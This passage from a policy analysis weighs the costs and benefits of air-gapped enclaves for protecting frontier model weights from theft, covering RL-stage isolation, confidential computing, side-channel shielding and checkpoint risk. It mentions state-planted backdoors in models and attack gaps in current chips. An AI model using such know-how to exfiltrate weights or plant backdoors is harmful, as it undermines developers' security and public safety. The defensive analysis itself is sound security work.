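4. The cost of isolation rises with the amount of hardware inside.

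Therefore, isolating the last stage now saves little compared with isolating everything.

The argument is roughly right for developers whose RL uses as much chip time as pretraining. But it only compares isolating the last stage with isolating all of training, so it can't show that isolation is impractical. It could equally be a reason to isolate all of training. It also ignores that last-stage isolation protects more when the RL stage is larger, because the pretrained weights left outside are then less useful to a thief.

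### What the developer saves and what a thief gains

If RL takes *r* times as much chip time as pretraining, leaving pretraining outside reduces the chip time spent in isolation by

saving = 1 / (1 + *r*)

A thief who takes the pretrained weights from the ordinary cluster avoids repeating exactly the same share of the training.

| Training run | RL relative to pretraining | Share left outside | Share a thief must still repeat |
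|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.05 | 95 percent | 5 percent |
| MiniMax M4 (measured in compute) | 0.2 | 83 percent | 17 percent |
| Equal stages | 1 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Beam | 2.2 | 31 percent | 69 percent |

Chip time doesn't show how large a building each stage of training needs. Beam's RL used far more chips at once than its pretraining, so an enclave large enough for the RL could also have done the pretraining in about 13 extra days, with no extra racks. However, the developer would have to pay for a fast network across all the chips, which most chips in an RL fleet don't need.

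It is unclear how many developers are in Beam's position. The evidence for parity comes mainly from xAI, Cursor and Reflection. MiniMax is well below parity, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed their split. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 implies a saving of 33 to 91 percent.

### When a large enclave is worth its cost

Even if the last stage is no longer small, protecting the finished model may justify a large site. Isolation pays for itself if

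extra cost of isolation < reduction in the chance of theft × harm from a theft

The developer needs the chips anyway, so the only extra costs are the security measures and the lost flexibility. Suppose these add 20 percent, or $200 million, to the cost of a $1 billion site and lower the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The extra spending is then worthwhile if a theft would do more than $2 billion of harm.

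A company and a country would put different numbers into this formula because, as Nevo points out, companies bear only a fraction of the harm. For example, if a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model, intending to exploit it in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer.

The benefit also depends on how the model is served after training. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights during serving, notes that training tends to run on purpose-built clusters under tight control, while serving customers spreads a model across rented chips and shared data centres. Unless the developer secures the serving hardware and data centres too, a training enclave protects a commercial model only until launch. In 2025 Thiergart listed whether inference could continue at all under SL5 as an open question.

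The case for a large enclave is therefore strongest for models that a developer keeps for itself. Thiergart and colleagues describe a primary use case in which a lab is close to fully automating AI research, and a model is worth more for the research it does internally than for the money it earns from customers. The developer could keep such a model in the enclave for its whole useful life.

### Protected execution on outside chips

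A developer could shrink the enclave if it could trust chips outside it with the weights, which is what confidential computing is meant to allow. The hardware shields a program's memory from the machine's owner and encrypts data on the links between chips. It also produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, so the developer can check that only approved code is running before releasing the key to the weights. If this were secure enough, the enclave would need to hold only the trainer, which accounts for about a sixth of the chips in Microsoft's largest RL job.

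Speed is not the main obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on one server with confidential computing on and off. With good settings, generating text on four or eight chips lost 1.5 to 3 percent of its throughput, and training on eight lost 10 to 13 percent. The arithmetic barely slowed. The slowdown came from encrypting traffic between chips and from a delay of at least 12 microseconds each time the host processor submitted work to a GPU. Poorly suited software raised the loss to between 30 and 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid both work for a company called Confidential.ai, but an academic study, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025), found a similar loss of 4 to 8 percent on H100s.

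RL rollouts suit the technique because they are long. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the loss fell from 14 percent for outputs of 256 tokens to about 1 percent for 2,048. Loading new weights should be manageable too, though Asad and Grunseid did not test this. Each protected chip can take in about 10 gigabytes a second, so eight could load a full 1 TB model in 13 seconds, or 2 to 4 percent of the time between Cursor's updates. Asad and Grunseid note that the protection blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, which would slow work spread over several servers.

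Security is the harder problem. Besides the dependence of Nvidia's Blackwell chips on the host's processor, Thiergart and colleagues find two main gaps in current chips:

- Chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, although a state could bribe a technician to tamper with a rented server.
- Nothing prevents a composition attack, in which an attacker chains together operations that are individually permitted in order to carry data out.

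They see promise in Ascend-CC, a research design that removes the host processor from the parts a developer has to trust, and in running only large blocks of operations that someone has checked for leaks. Hardware changes take years, and developers have to ask for them before the manufacturer finishes designing the chip.

Nvidia describes the protection in its newer Vera Rubin system as covering a full rack, and VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This makes tapping the connections much less useful, but an attacker who can open a chip and probe the decrypted weights inside remains a threat.

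*AI Security Priorities* warns that even the most advanced deployments of confidential computing depend on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. It instead proposes a secure weight module, a dedicated device that would store the weights and run the model inside a tamper-resistant case, without an operating system. The complete device is probably several years away, and its proposed write-once weight store would be awkward for a rollout fleet that needs new weights every few minutes.

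Even perfectly secure chips would not solve the problem of capping outbound data, because a connection fast enough to update an outside fleet could also carry out the full weights within hours. The developer would then have no fallback if the encryption or the chips failed. Every machine that holds the full weights should therefore be inside the enclave if the developer is defending against the most capable states, though confidential computing on outside chips may well be enough against criminals who attack only over the network.

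### How the cost of isolation grows

Some costs of isolation rise with every chip, and others are much the same for any enclave:

total cost = fixed costs + cost per chip × number of chips

The equipment for each rack seems fairly cheap. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates that the parts for metal enclosures, power filters, jammers and sensors would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks. That is 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the cost of the racks. For the 155 racks of a 10^25 FLOP run, the parts would cost between $0.7 million and $3 million.

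An SL5 enclave would cost more than MIRI's estimate. That estimate came from three weeks' research into a different problem, in which a data centre's owner has agreed to inspections and wants to avoid being caught cheating. It excludes guards and inspections, and it assumes that leaks of a few kilobits per second are acceptable. At 5 kilobits per second, one group of racks would take about 50 years to leak a 1 TB model. But if every group among the largest scenario's 4,700 racks leaked at that rate and a thief could collect everything, it would take about a month. A larger enclave therefore needs better shielding on each rack, as well as more shielding in total.

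The draft standard would require much stronger shielding, enough to weaken radio signals by a factor of 10 billion. MIRI notes that this would be hard to achieve for AI racks because they need so many openings for air, power cables and optical fibre. But even if shielding cost twenty times MIRI's estimate, it would add only 2 to 10 percent to the price of the racks.

Encryption also slows each chip. If Asad and Grunseid's figures held for a job like Microsoft's, the developer would need about 5 percent more chips to compensate.

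The other costs depend more on people than on chips. Under the draft, only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The company must rescreen them every 13 months. Repairs will need more escorts as the site grows, but an enclave of any size needs a vetting system, legal work and rewritten research software.

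Slower research could be the largest drawback of isolation. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, that American clearances take too long, and that many key engineers are not US citizens. *AI Security Priorities* adds that overly strict vetting can make a company less attractive to talented staff. A researcher who has to wait for someone to test and sign each piece of code loses about the same time whether the enclave holds 1,500 chips or 25,000.

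If these fixed costs dominate, the premise that an enclave's cost rises with its hardware is mostly wrong. A small enclave would then be nearly as expensive as a large one, so isolating only the last stage would never have saved much money.

Last-stage isolation lets the staff who work on pretraining, data and small models carry on as before. That advantage shrinks as more research moves to RL. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, post-training and RL already take most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute, so most researchers at such companies may need access to the enclave anyway.

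There is little direct evidence on total cost. Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars, but that is about what an ordinary gigawatt data centre costs, so we can't tell from it how much of the money would go to security.

### Isolating the whole campus from the start

A developer could respond to the growth of RL by putting all of training behind the air gap. It would no longer have to decide where the last stage begins, no pretrained weights would sit on an ordinary cluster, and nobody could plant a backdoor there that the developer would then carry inside. Beam's figures suggest that this may need no more hardware than isolating RL alone.

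The strictest rules would not have to apply everywhere. The draft lets staff write and test code interactively in the wider air-gapped network, as long as their machines have no direct access to protected weights. That network can also include offices in cities such as San Francisco, which partly answers Thiergart's earlier worry that engineers would refuse to move to a remote site.

Screening the training data as it enters the enclave would be a large task. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 24 billion documents at 1,000 tokens each. If the screening software flagged only one document in 100,000, people would have 240,000 to review, although the draft allows them to review a sample. An enclave for RL alone would have far less data to screen.

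A campus also takes a long time to prepare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. A developer that wants to protect a model it will train next year can't wait that long.

### Isolating only the last tenth of a run

A developer could also run most of RL on an ordinary cluster and move only the final part into an enclave. If a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 20,000 H100s for 60 days, the last 10 percent would occupy the same chips for six days. The enclave would be no smaller than one for the whole run, although it could serve ten times as many runs. With an enclave of 2,000 chips, the last 10 percent would take 60 days, and the model would be ready after 114 days instead of 60.

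The bigger problem is that a copy of the model remains outside the enclave. During a long run, the training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which it can restart after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A thief who stole the last checkpoint saved before the move would have a nearly finished model.

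*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* models the gains from RL with an S-shaped curve, which gives a rough estimate of how close to finished a checkpoint would be if it were stolen after nine tenths of a run's compute. The curve's midpoint is the compute at which a run has made half the possible gain. With the curve's steepness *B* set to 1, a run that stops at ten times its midpoint compute makes 90.9 percent of the possible gain. The stolen checkpoint would already have made 90.0 percent, which is 99 percent of the finished model's improvement from RL. If the run stops at the midpoint, where the curve is steeper, the checkpoint still has about 95 percent of that improvement. A thief who wanted the rest would need 10^24 FLOP, or about 2,000 H100s for 60 days, along with suitable tasks.

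This calculation assumes that the tasks stay the same throughout. A developer could save its most sensitive tasks for the end, such as those that teach offensive hacking or draw on classified data, and the checkpoint outside the enclave would then lack those skills. A short isolated phase makes sense in that case, but it does very little to protect the model's general ability.

### Waiting for a capability threshold

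The remaining response is to isolate only models that pass a capability threshold, as the draft standard would and as Nevo's "emergency" facilities would allow. This focuses effort on the models that matter most, whatever the balance between pretraining and RL, and lets the developer work at full speed until a model passes the threshold.

An enclave might not be ready when a developer needs it. Even if the SL5 Task Force meets its goal of activation within six months, a developer whose model crossed the threshold halfway through a 60-day run would have to finish the run outside the enclave or stop it for up to six months. Stopping is expensive because the chips sit idle, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost compute time already complicates decisions about how to contain a security incident. Moving into a facility that was already running would be much faster,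 but the developer would have had to pay for it in advance.

Checkpoints from just before the crossing are a problem here too. The developer can delete its own copies or move them into the enclave, but it can't take back a copy that someone has already stolen.

A developer could avoid much of this by deciding before a run begins whether to isolate it. If the previous model came close to the threshold, or smaller runs suggested that the next one would cross it, the whole RL stage would run inside the enclave. These forecasts can be wrong, so the developer would need to leave a margin and would sometimes isolate a model that never reaches the threshold. This seems the most practical of the three responses for the next few years, provided that an enclave large enough for a full RL run already exists. If pretraining alone might take a model over the threshold, pretraining would have to happen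 inside the enclave too.

### Whether a developer can afford the delay

People who think an air gap is workable can point to intelligence agencies and armed forces, which have long developed software on isolated networks. Governments also isolate large computers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory plans a high-performance computing facility of about 329,000 square feet, with two data halls and an adjacent staff building. The facility will follow the American standard for rooms where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. The SL5 draft bases its building rules on the same standard.

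Unlike earlier developers on isolated networks, an AI company could run its own coding models inside the enclave. It would still lack outside tools and would have to negotiate for copies of the ones it needed most. Starting early would help, because a company that moves gradually can try out options such as secure offices near its employees' homes, while one that moves during an emergency will probably just ban remote work.

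The government comparison shows that large isolated sites can be built and run. It is weaker evidence that a company could use one and keep up with its rivals, because secret government programmes can rely on citizens with security clearances and rarely have a competitor releasing a better product every few months. Nevo, who supports SL5, accepts that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security and its rivals don't.

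A simple comparison shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that isolation prevents theft completely but slows research by a fraction *s*, that the chance of theft without it is *p* per year, and that a theft would wipe out a lead of *L* months. Isolation then protects more of the lead than it costs if

12 × *s* < *p* × *L*

If isolation slows a developer with a six-month lead by 20 percent, the developer loses 2.4 months a year, so the chance of theft would have to exceed 40 percent a year for isolation to be worthwhile. With a 5 percent slowdown, the chance would only have to exceed 10 percent. Nobody has published a measured slowdown for frontier research behind an air gap, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a poor substitute, because losing a few weeks is different from working more slowly permanently.

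The comparison leaves out sabotage. Thiergart argues that if two countries were almost equally advanced in automating AI research, each would have a strong incentive to damage the other's models, and a developer that lost weeks or months at that point might never catch up. On this view, protection is worth having even when a developer has no lead for a rival to steal.

If every leading American developer accepted the same slowdown, none would lose ground to the others, although all could lose ground to foreign developers. Public money could pay for buildings and vetting, as Nevo recommends, but it would not recover the time researchers lose to the rules inside the enclave.
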